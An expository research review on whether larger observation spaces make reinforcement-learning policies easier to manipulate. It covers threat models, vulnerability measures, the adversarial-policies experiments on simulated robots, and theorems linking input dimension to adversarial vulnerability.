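# Whether Larger Observation Spaces Make Reinforcement-Learning Policies More Vulnerable to Adversarial Manipulation

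## Observations, attacks and how vulnerability is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a trading system. At each time step it receives an observation, which is a list of numbers about its surroundings, and its policy turns that observation into an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and someone who can influence a neural network's inputs can often find inputs that make it act badly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) suggests that observing more improves an agent's performance in ordinary conditions but also makes it more vulnerable to an adversary.

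Their experiments used pairs of simulated robots in contests, such as one robot trying to run past another. One of these robots will be the running example. The state consists of the position and velocity of every joint in both bodies, and the forces on them. Each robot's observation contains the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints. An action drives the robot's motors, and the simulator computes the next state from the current one and both robots' actions. The robot receives rewards during the contest or at the end, such as a positive number for a win.

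The return adds up the rewards of one episode. In the standard definition, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give in their survey of attacks and defences, later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π). The problem is a Markov decision process if the agent observes the whole state, and a partially observable Markov decision process if the observation leaves something out, as it does for the robot. The partially observable version adds a fixed rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

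### Three meanings of a larger observation space

The observation space is the set of all inputs a policy can receive at one time step. A "larger" observation space can mean one that has more dimensions, one that carries more information about the state, or one that an attacker controls more of. These three properties often increase together, so they are easy to confuse.

The observation dimension is how many numbers make up one observation. It is 17 for a common simulated two-legged walker and 376 for a simulated humanoid. It does not measure how much information those numbers carry. Suppose a designer adds a channel through which the opponent can send one of 50 tokens, and encodes the token "one-hot", as 50 numbers of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) added such a channel to a simple two-player game. The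 observation grows by 50 dimensions, but the channel can carry at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits per step. A single number from 1 to 50 would carry the same information, while fifty independent binary numbers would carry 50 bits. An opponent in a competitive game also has no reason to send anything true, so the channel may carry no information about the state.

Copying each pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image into a two-by-two block increases the observation from 10,000 numbers to 40,000 without adding information. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) assumes for simplicity that states and observations correspond one to one, so every encoding of the state is equally informative, whatever its length.

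The attacker-controlled part consists of the components an adversary can influence, so it depends on the adversary as much as on the observation. An opponent of the running robot who can only move its own body controls the numbers for its joint positions. Gleave and colleagues count 24 of these when the opponent is a humanoid and 15 when it is a four-legged "ant". An intruder in the robot's sensor software might control every number. Similarly, enlarging the image quadruples the attacker-controlled part for an attacker who edits pixels but does not change it for one who places objects in front of the camera.

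A test by Gleave and colleagues shows why the distinction matters for interpreting experiments. They built a masked victim by replacing the opponent's joint positions in its observation with constant values typical of the start of a game. Masking keeps the observation the same length, but it both reduces the information about the state and removes the part the attacker controls. Any change in the robot's behaviour could therefore come from either effect, but not from a change in dimension.

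### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge. The policy under attack is the victim.

In a perturbation attack, the attacker alters the victim's observation directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its usual formal description, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It takes an ordinary Markov decision process, with states S, actions A, reward function R, transition probabilities p and discount γ, and adds a set B(s) for every state s, listing the false states that the attacker may present in place of s. The attacker is a function ν with ν(s) in B(s). Each time step then runs as follows:

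- the environment is in the true state s;
- the policy receives ν(s) and draws an action a from π(· | ν(s));
- the environment moves to a next state drawn from p(· | s, a), which depends on the true s.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a wall because its GPS reading is slightly wrong and it plans from the false position. In their experiments, B(s) contains every state whose coordinates each differ from those of s by at most ε, the perturbation budget. In symbols, ‖ν(s) − s‖∞ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate.

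A partially observable process cannot express this, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance, whereas the attacker picks the false state that hurts this particular policy most. For a fixed policy the worst case has a definite value in every state:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The minimum ranges over false observations ŝ, while p and R use the true s. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to this value. They also proved that there may be no best policy against such an attacker, since raising one state's worst-case value can lower another's. In their three-state example, which bears directly on observation size, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing once the attacker swaps the states' appearances. A policy that acts at random,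 ignoring its observation, earns the same as before.

How much can the attacker take? Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct a constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound and arrive at

J(π) − J(πʷᶜ) ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × D,

where πʷᶜ is the policy under the strongest attacker and R_max the largest possible reward in absolute value. D measures how far the attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the states the policy visits. The number of dimensions appears nowhere. It can matter only through D, by giving the attacker more ways to move the actions. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 20,000 R_max, while no two returns can differ by more than 200 R_max, so it gives no guidance unless D is below 0.01.

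Budgets from different studies are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues apply ε to rescaled coordinates in their robot tasks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies it to raw coordinates, before the victim does any rescaling, so in that paper the same ε means something different for each robot. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can also read the victim's network, while the 2026 attacker works from recordings of safe behaviour and makes no test queries to the victim.

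An adversarial policy is an opponent that an attacker trains against a fixed victim. It cannot edit the victim's observations directly and affects them only by acting in the environment they share. Gleave and colleagues describe the setting as a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends on both players' actions. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem that needs only samples of the victim's actions. Such an attacker controls fewer of the values in the victim's observation than a perturbation attacker does, but it can change them much more, by moving its body into any pose it can reach. It can also win by pushing the victim over, so a win does not by itself show that the victim's observations were the weak point.

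Other attackers can only add messages. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) defines a cheap-talk channel as a set of extra observation components m that affect neither the transitions nor the reward, so p(· | s, m, a) = p(· | s, m′, a) and R(s, m, a) = R(s, m′, a) for any two messages m and m′. The attacker chooses m as a fixed function of the state. The messages hide nothing from the victim, and they give it no new information if it already receives the state. The paper's practical examples are interactive billboards in the view of self-driving cars, tags on content that feeds a recommender system, and market orders placed too far from the current price to trade.

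Attacks also differ in timing. All the attacks above can target a finished policy, but an attacker may instead interfere while the victim is still learning. Wu and colleagues class tampering with training data as poisoning. The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) tests attacks on the reward signal separately during and after training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a response during training and triggers it later. Lu and colleagues' attacker does this using only the cheap-talk channel.

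### Measures of vulnerability

Work on perturbation attacks mainly uses two measures: the return under attack, J(πʷᶜ), and the drop from the unattacked return, J(π) − J(πʷᶜ). Andam and colleagues treat them as separate training goals, setting either a minimum for the first or a maximum for the second. The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A earns 100 without an attacker and 60 with one, while policy B earns 50 and 45. B is more robust as measured by the drop, since it loses only 5 while A loses 40, but A still earns more under attack.

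The same pattern appears in published results. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared its own training method, Advis, with an older one, Radial, on a simulated running robot. Zhang and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot with PPO, a standard algorithm, and then again with an attacker present at every training step.

| Policy | Unattacked return | Return under attack | Drop |
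|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B (invented) | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Runner, Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 670 |
| Runner, Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 26 |
| Hopper, plain PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 2,434 |
| Hopper, PPO trained under attack | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Advis's lead under attack is small compared with the variation in both methods' results, so the running policies are nearly tied on performance under attack, though they differ widely in how far their performance drops. The hopping results are clearer, because the policy with almost no drop never learned to hop and its performance could hardly fall.

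If extra observations raise a policy's return when it is not under attack, the policy also has more return to lose. A study that reports only the drop in return under attack could then find that larger observation spaces make policies more vulnerable, even where the policy with more observations earns more under every attack tried.

Dividing by the unattacked return does not fully solve the problem. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) measure return at five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divide the area under the resulting curve by the unattacked baseline, so that 1.0 means no loss. Their undefended PPO policy for landing a simulated spacecraft scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under three attacks. The policy was close to random to begin with, and small perturbations happened to improve its return.

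In games with a winner, the usual measure of vulnerability is the attacker's win rate. This needs a baseline, because some victims often lose to opponents that are not trying to exploit them. In Gleave and colleagues' soccer game, opponents that moved at random or not at all won up to half the time. A more informative measure is how much more often the adversarial policy beats a victim than these opponents and ordinary trained ones do.

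Czempin and Gleave measure vulnerability by the number of training steps an attacker needs before it beats the victim. In a laser-tag game, their attackers needed on average fewer than 15 million steps against victims that had trained for 25 million. This measures how much training an attack takes, not how much damage it does. It can also mislead when observation size varies. Andam and colleagues point out that an attacker that learns to output a whole false state has more to learn as the state gains dimensions. A higher step count may then reflect the attacker's harder search more than the victim's robustness.

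All four measures depend on which attacker the researchers found. A successful attack gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, and a failed one proves very little. At the same budget, random noise left Zhang and colleagues' plain PPO hopper with a return of 2,915, while their strongest attack left it with 734. Andam and colleagues therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200, and found that the attacker settings most effective against one defence were often ineffective against another. A fair comparison needs an adaptive attack, one trained or computed afresh against each victim. Andam and colleagues also advise against averaging over all attackers, since a good average can hide a catastrophic failure. They instead report the minimum return and the mean over the worst few per cent of attackers (conditional value at risk).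 Even the choice of percentage can matter. On a simulated walking robot, Advis outperformed a rival method when they averaged over the worst 2 per cent or fewer, but did worse when they included more.

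## The claim that seeing more makes a policy easier to manipulate

Gleave and colleagues' paper mainly aims to show that adversarial policies exist, and it discusses the trade-off between ordinary performance and vulnerability in only a few sentences. They contrast their victims with an ideal Bayesian agent, which, by a theorem of I. J. Good's, never expects to lose by receiving free information. They then hypothesize, more narrowly, that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker-controlled part of their observation has more dimensions.

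The paper does not lay this out as an argument in steps. Combined with an interview that Gleave gave to Filan (2020), it supports a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. In ordinary play, a policy does better if its observation includes its opponent.
2. The opponent determines that part of the observation just by moving.
3. Training covers a small fraction of what an opponent could do, and outside that fraction the policy may respond very badly.
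4. An attacker can find those bad responses at modest cost.
5. Without that part of the observation, the attack stops working.
6. The more numbers that part contains, the more untried combinations an attacker can search.

If all of this holds, an adversary attacks a policy through the same observed numbers that help the policy against an ordinary opponent, and adding more of them strengthens both effects. The experiments support most of these steps in at least one game, but the only evidence for the last step is a single comparison between two kinds of robot.

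### The games and the attack

The victims came from outside the project. Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had built a set of two-player contests in the physics simulator MuJoCo and released the policies they trained. Gleave told Filan that his team attacked these ready-made policies so that no one could blame the results on bad training of their own. They used four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. There is one victim, the runner.
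- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between humanoids. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it stays near the goal. The three victims are kickers.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and a wrestler wins by still standing after the other has fallen. There are three victims.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots, with four victims.

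Bansal's team trained all of them by self-play, in which each policy plays against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against opponents that were also trained to win, so one might expect them to be hard to exploit.

Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new adversary against it from random starting weights for 20 million steps, between 1.5 and 2.9 per cent of the victims' own training. The adversary received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. They trained five adversaries per victim with different random seeds and kept the best. Training each one took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave told Filan that he had not expected this to work, because a beginner rarely beats a proficient opponent and so has little to learn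 from, but his co-author Michael Dennis persisted with it.

The adversarial blocker drops to the ground and never stands up. It twists its limbs into odd positions, and the runner fails to reach the line although nothing is in its way. This blocker wins 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker trained by self-play. Gleave and colleagues report that an adversarial goalie, which also lies on the ground, wins 93 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent for a normal goalie. In sumo, the adversary kneels in the middle of the ring because it would lose at once if it fell over. Against the median victim, it wins 63 per cent of games, compared with 71 per cent for a normal opponent.

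Strange behaviour alone does not have this effect. Opponents that move at random or go limp win less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. Gleave also told Filan that the OpenAI team had applied random forces to one of the victims and that it withstood them well. The runner can cope with many odd situations, but an attacker that searches systematically can still find one that makes it fail.

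The choice of games already reflected a belief about observation size. Gleave explained in the same interview that the opponent's joint positions give an attacker enough numbers to confuse the victim. In simpler games, where each player is a point on a plane, an attacker would control only two coordinates. He suspected the attack would be hard to carry out in those games, but he had not tested this.

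### Masking the victim

The most direct evidence for the trade-off comes from masked victims, which receive constant values in place of their opponent's joint positions. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker wins 47 per cent of games against the unmasked runner and 78 per cent against the masked one, so the runner benefits from knowing where its opponent is. But masking helps the runner against the adversary, which wins 86 per cent of games against the unmasked runner and loses 99 per cent against the masked one. The mask doesn't change the physics, so the adversary must have been winning through the runner's observations. Gleave and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern in the other games.

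Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes an independent reimplementation that used newly trained adversaries but the same OpenAI victims. Its results for this game are close to the originals. The table gives the percentage of games the runner wins.

| Runner | Normal blocker (original) | Adversary (original) | Normal blocker (reimplementation) | Adversary (reimplementation) |
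|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 53 | 14 | 49 | 30 |
| Masked | 22 | 99 | 25 | 99 |

On the original figures, masking would be the better choice if more than about 27 per cent of the runner's opponents were adversaries, but this assumes that adversaries never adapt, and an attacker would. Gleave and colleagues tested both runners against the same adversary and did not train a new one against the masked runner. An adversary that has only learned to lie on the ground in a confusing pose is no obstacle to a runner that receives no information about it. The 99 per cent result therefore shows how the first attack worked, but it is little evidence of how well the masked runner would do against an attack designed for it.

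In the table, the normal blocker wins 78 per cent of games against the masked runner without having trained against it, so the best attack on that runner must win at least that often. The best attack on the unmasked runner must win at least 86 per cent. In the reimplementation, the minimums are 75 per cent for the masked runner and 70 per cent for the unmasked one. Judged by the most successful opponent tried against each runner, masking helped slightly in the original study and hurt slightly in the reimplementation.

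The mask is also an imperfect test of observing less. Gleave (2020) explains in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that the altered observation goes to the original victim policy, with its weights unchanged. That policy learned to respond to its opponent's position, and the mask gives it a false position at almost every step. A runner trained from the start without this information might have learned a more suitable strategy, such as veering left or right at random, and might then have lost fewer than 78 per cent of its games to the normal blocker. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much observing less harms performance. It also does not show how exploitable such a runner would be, because it included no policy trained on a smaller observation space.

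The reimplementation suggests that a false input can do a lot of damage by itself. Against a goalie that exerts no force, the first kicker wins 60 per cent of games without a mask and 0.5 per cent with one. Missing information can hardly explain that drop, since the kicker has little to respond to when the goalie exerts no force. The Safe RL Team attribute it to how they built the mask. They held the goalie's position relative to the kicker constant, so the goalie appears to move along with the kicker. They say that Gleave and colleagues instead updated the relative position as the victim moved, which the Safe RL Team considered unrealistic for an environment they treated as a black box. Their own masks failed as a defence in every game except You Shall Not Pass. The effect of a mask thus depends on the value it substitutes as well as the information it removes.

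### Circular rankings and self-play

The masking results form a cycle. The masked runner beats the adversarial blocker, which beats the unmasked runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner. A game is transitive if one can rank policies so that higher-ranked ones beat lower-ranked ones. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, but penalty shootouts and sumo seem close to transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. Gleave and colleagues were surprised that a policy that cannot stand up beats one that plays well, yet loses to a masked copy of that policy.

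This matters because self-play depends on something like transitivity. Each policy learns to beat recent versions of its opponent, which is meant to make it stronger against other opponents too. In a circular game, a policy can improve against its current opponent while getting worse against an older one. The usual proofs that self-play converges assume this does not happen.

Gleave points out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a victim that played its part of a Nash equilibrium would not be exploitable. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The attacks show that self-play had not reached one. Gleave told Filan that his team also tried starting the attack from a normal self-play opponent instead of random weights, but the opponent did not improve at all. Self-play had settled at a point where small changes brought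 that opponent no advantage, even though a completely different policy could win easily.

This supports the idea that training covers too little of what opponents can do, which Gleave expected to be a general weakness of self-play wherever the observation has enough dimensions. But it also weakens the conclusion about observation size. A runner at equilibrium could receive the same observations as the OpenAI runner and not have this weakness, so the size of the observation space cannot by itself have made the OpenAI runner exploitable.

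### What happens inside the victim

To find out why the poses work, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations (outputs of internal units) from the victim's network at each of 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from games against one normal opponent, using 20 clusters. The fitted model assigns a likelihood to any other set of activations, and a low likelihood means that the network is in a state it rarely enters in normal play.

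The adversary produced the activations with the lowest likelihood. Activations from other normal opponents were almost as likely as those from held-out games against the first normal opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those from an opponent moving at random. A second method, t-SNE, plots the activations on a plane so that similar ones tend to be close together. In these plots, the adversary's points were separate from the normal opponent's and more spread out than even the random opponent's. The Safe RL Team repeated both analyses and also found that the adversary produced unusual activations in most cases.

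Unusual activations cannot be the whole explanation, though. The random opponent's activations were only slightly more likely than the adversary's, yet the random opponent almost never wins in You Shall Not Pass. The analysis also compares opponents of a single victim with a fixed observation size, so it doesn't test whether a larger observation would have made the victim more vulnerable.

Gleave offered Filan a guess about the mechanism. Self-play teaches a policy to use any feature of its observation that helps it win, including features that are easy to manipulate. If the direction a goalie faces usually predicts which way it will dive, a kicker could learn to step the other way when it sees the goalie turn. An adversarial goalie could then exaggerate the cue by putting its limbs in a position that no normal goalie adopts. The kicker's normally useful response would become so large that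 the kicker loses its balance. Gleave added that he did not think anyone understood well what was going on.

If the guess is right, it is the best reason to believe in a real trade-off, because the same learned response to the cue helps the policy in ordinary play and makes it vulnerable to manipulation. A policy without the cue would lose both the benefit and the vulnerability. But a policy might learn to use the cue only when the cue is within its normal range, which would keep most of the benefit without the vulnerability.

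Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million steps, with half of the episodes against the adversary and half against a normal opponent, and kept its observation the same size. They report that the adversary's win rate fell from 86 to 11 per cent, while the runner did only slightly worse against a normal opponent. This particular weakness was therefore not an unavoidable result of observing the opponent.

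The team then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won 88 per cent of games against that runner and 76 per cent against the original. By win rate alone, the defence gained nothing. Gleave still considers the retrained runner meaningfully more robust, because the new adversary trips it up instead of flailing on the ground. Tripping is partly a physical attack, and a runner that observed less would have no obvious protection from it. Masking the retrained runner in games against the new adversary would show how much of the 88 per cent still depends on what the runner observes.

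### Ants and humanoids

Masking cannot test the hypothesis about the number of dimensions, so Gleave and colleagues compared the two sumo games. They based the hypothesis on research into image classifiers, where several theorems link vulnerability to the number of inputs. The attack did much better against the humanoids than against the ants. The reimplementation found the same pattern, although its attack was weaker.

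| Victim | Attacker-controlled numbers | Attack's win rate (original) | Attack's win rate (reimplementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid 1 | 24 | 87% | 70% |
| Humanoid 2 | 24 | 63% | 12% |
| Humanoid 3 | 24 | 44% | 36% |
| Ants 1 to 4 | 15 | at most 12% | failed on all four |

The adversaries failed against ants. In the Safe RL Team's results, the ant victims won 60 to 71 per cent of games against the adversaries and only 34 to 44 per cent against normal opponents. The victims did about as well against the adversaries as against an ant that did nothing.

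This is much harder to attribute to the number of dimensions. The three humanoid victims have the same body and face the same 24 dimensions, yet the attack's win rate against them ranges from 44 to 87 per cent. That 43-point spread is larger than the gap between the most robust humanoid and the ants. Relative to a normal opponent, the adversary gains 39 points in You Shall Not Pass and 13 in Kick and Defend, but loses 8 in Sumo Humans, although all three games have 24 dimensions. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the attack is weaker in sumo because the adversary has to stay upright, which rules out most of the contorted poses. If so, the range of poses an attacker can safely adopt matters, and the number of joints does not measure it.

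Memory further complicates the count. The sumo victims and the kickers have recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, so an attacker can influence them through a sequence of positions. Filan raised this in the interview, and Gleave agreed that even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors, a network has a high-dimensional input if it remembers its opponent's moves. The runner has no memory and faces 24 numbers at a time, but it is the victim in the game where the adversary gained most over a normal opponent. This may be chance, since there is only one runner.

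The ant's body is also more stable than the humanoid's. It has four legs and a low centre of mass, and Gleave told Filan that it can stay up by applying a roughly constant force at its joints, while a humanoid has to balance all the time. In sumo the attacker wins when the victim falls. A confusing pose might disturb an ant's policy as much as a humanoid's without making the ant fall. Gleave acknowledged this problem and said it is hard to avoid in robotics, because bodies with more joints are generally harder to control.

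Draws also affect the comparison. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) found in *Imitating Opponent to Win* that an ant victim can often force a draw by jumping to the ground before its opponent touches it. Gleave and colleagues had changed the original scoring rule so that an untouched fall counts as a loss, which should make such draws rarer in their version. Still, when an attacker's win rate is low, many of the other games may be draws rather than wins for the victim.

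Bui and colleagues report draws separately, which makes it possible to check this. In their tests, Gleave and colleagues' attack won 22 per cent of games against humanoids and 10 per cent against ants, a much smaller gap than in the original paper. The victims' win rates give a clearer picture. The humanoid victim's win rate fell from 93 per cent against a normal opponent to 39 per cent against the adversary, while the ant victim's rose from 44 to 59 per cent. The difference between the two bodies therefore remains when draws are excluded, at least for this attack. In about 80 per cent of games, later attacks did stop ant victims from winning, almost always by drawing.

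Filan suggested a better test, in which an ant attacks a humanoid. The victim's body and balance would stay the same, but the part of its observation that the attacker controls would shrink from 24 numbers to 15. Gleave thought the experiment would be interesting, but his team had used only the OpenAI policies, and none of those had trained for such a match. Even this test would not isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, since an ant also differs from a humanoid in its reach and in how it can push.

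## The mathematical argument from many inputs

Gleave and colleagues took their hypothesis about dimensions from research on image classifiers, networks that assign each image to a category. An attacker can often make a classifier choose the wrong category by changing an image so slightly that people do not notice. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. A weighted sum can show why many small changes can have a large effect, and when they do not.

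### How small changes add up

Suppose a policy computes one output, such as the force of a motor, from d inputs as o = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Let the weights be drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Designers usually scale the initial weights this way because it keeps the output about the same size for any number of inputs. If the inputs are typically about 1 in size, so is the output.

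An attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the output as far as possible, it adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. All the terms then push in the same direction, and the output moves by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) ≈ ε × d × 0.8/√d = 0.8ε√d.

The 0.8 is √(2/π), the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The sum has d terms, and each weight shrinks like 1/√d, so the sum grows like √d. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by about ε regardless of d.

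Suppose the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change, so that √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) is at most r, where δᵢ is the change to input i. The attacker does best by changing each input in proportion to its weight. This moves the output by r√(w₁² + … + w_d²) ≈ r, which does not depend on d. The table uses ε = 0.1 and r = 0.4, which is the length of a change of 0.1 to each of 16 inputs.

| Inputs (d) | Worst case, 0.1 per input | Random noise, 0.1 per input | Worst case, total length 0.4 |
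|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 256 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the attacker can change each input by up to a fixed amount, they can move the output by a third of its usual size when there are 16 inputs and by eight times its usual size when there are 10,000. Extra inputs do not help the attacker if the limit is instead on the total length of the change, because they have to spread the same change across more inputs.

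The appropriate budget depends on the attacker. An intruder who must keep every sensor's error within its normal tolerance has a limit per input, and Zhang and colleagues use this kind of limit in their attacks on policies. A limit of ε on each of d inputs allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to ε√d, so the attacker's total budget grows with the number of inputs. This larger budget accounts for part of any increase in vulnerability under such a limit.

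The growth also requires the attacker to control each input independently. If the inputs form m equal groups and the attacker must shift every input in a group by the same amount, positive and negative weights within each group partly cancel, and the worst case falls to about 0.8ε√m. For example, copying each pixel of an image into a two-by-two block doubles the worst case if the attacker can edit the copies separately, but leaves it unchanged if the attacker edits the image before the pixels are copied.

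A policy with many inputs is not necessarily fragile. If a policy averages 10,000 sensors that all measure the same quantity, each reading has a weight of 1/10,000, and an attacker who changes every reading by ε moves the average by only ε. The policy's vulnerability therefore also depends on whether training produces weights that shrink like 1/d or only like 1/√d as the number of inputs, d, grows.

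### From one sum to a trained network

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended this reasoning to deep networks. In place of the weights they used the gradient ∂ₓL, which lists how quickly the network's loss L, a measure of its error, changes with each input. Their lemma concerns an attack of size at most ε in the norm ‖·‖_p. To a first approximation, the attack can raise the loss by

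ε‖∂ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual of ‖·‖_p. When the budget limits the change to each input, p is infinite and q is 1, so the damage depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, p and q are both 2, so the damage depends on the gradient's Euclidean length. These are the two budgets in the table. The approximation treats the loss as linear near the original input, so it is reliable only for small changes.

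To compare images of different sizes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the attacker's budget to ε_p = ε_∞d^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. They argue that this also keeps the ratio of image to perturbation constant, so it might match what a person would notice. With this budget, the damage is proportional to d times the typical size of one gradient component, whichever norm the attacker uses. Vulnerability therefore stays constant only if the components shrink like 1/d. Their main theorem shows that in a newly initialised network they shrink only like 1/√d, so vulnerability grows like √d.

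The theorem covers feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, with fully connected or convolutional layers. Each unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and the proof assumes that this switches off half the units regardless of the weights. It also assumes that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. The result does not depend on the depth or arrangement of the layers. However, training makes the weights depend on one another, so the proof applies only before training. The theorem also implies that the gradient's Euclidean length does not depend on d, so vulnerability under a fixed Euclidean budget again does not grow with d.

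To test whether the prediction holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They copied adjacent pixels to increase the image width from 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256, which raised the dimension without adding information. They then trained separate networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The networks were about equally accurate at every size, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew like √d, and vulnerability increased with it.

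They also trained networks on images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step to raise the loss and then brings the result back within the budget. As the attack budget used in training grew, vulnerability depended less on image size, until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy stayed almost unchanged until the dependence had nearly disappeared, then began to fall. At any given accuracy, these networks were about equally vulnerable whatever the image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that this training in effect recovers the original 32-pixel image.

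Their last experiment is more relevant to a designer deciding whether to make an observation smaller. It used about 80,000 photographs that were originally 256 pixels wide, so shrinking them removed real detail. Robust training gave a much better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on the full images than on the shrunken ones, so in this case it was better to keep the inputs and change the training.

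Robust training did not completely solve the problem. Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, networks may return to their behaviour at initialisation. If policies do the same, an opponent that creates unfamiliar situations would benefit most.

### Theorems about the geometry of the data

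Other theorems derive vulnerability from how the data are distributed, and some of them apply to every possible classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier must tell which. They proved that if a classifier is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

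Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 99 per cent, the distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit in one cap around a pole, a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, so it is close to almost every other point.

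In an experiment with 500 dimensions, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

This theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. A simpler network with a structure suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, and so had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points instead, it did have adversarial examples.

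*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) drops the assumption that the classifier makes errors. Images are points in a cube with n dimensions, and every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest value of the probability density of some class, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an image that the classifier puts in another class, with probability at least

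1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This form uses an exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The dimension n does not appear, but the cube's diagonal has length √n (about 55 for an image of 3,072 numbers), so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the diagonal as n grows. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and an attacker with ε = 2 succeeds on practically every image.

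The guarantee depends on U, however. With ε = 2, it is empty once U exceeds about 3.6 million, and a class that occupies a small part of a high-dimensional cube can easily have a far higher density. The result is also weak when the limit is on the change to each pixel, as in much of the work on policies. Useful values of ε are then below 1, and Shafahi and colleagues note that the guarantee becomes empty in high dimensions.

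Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make almost the opposite assumption about the data. They suppose that each class lies on a surface of low dimension k inside a space of high dimension d, and attribute vulnerability to the codimension, d − k. A classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still mislabel points just off it, and a higher codimension gives the attacker more directions in which to push an input off the surface.

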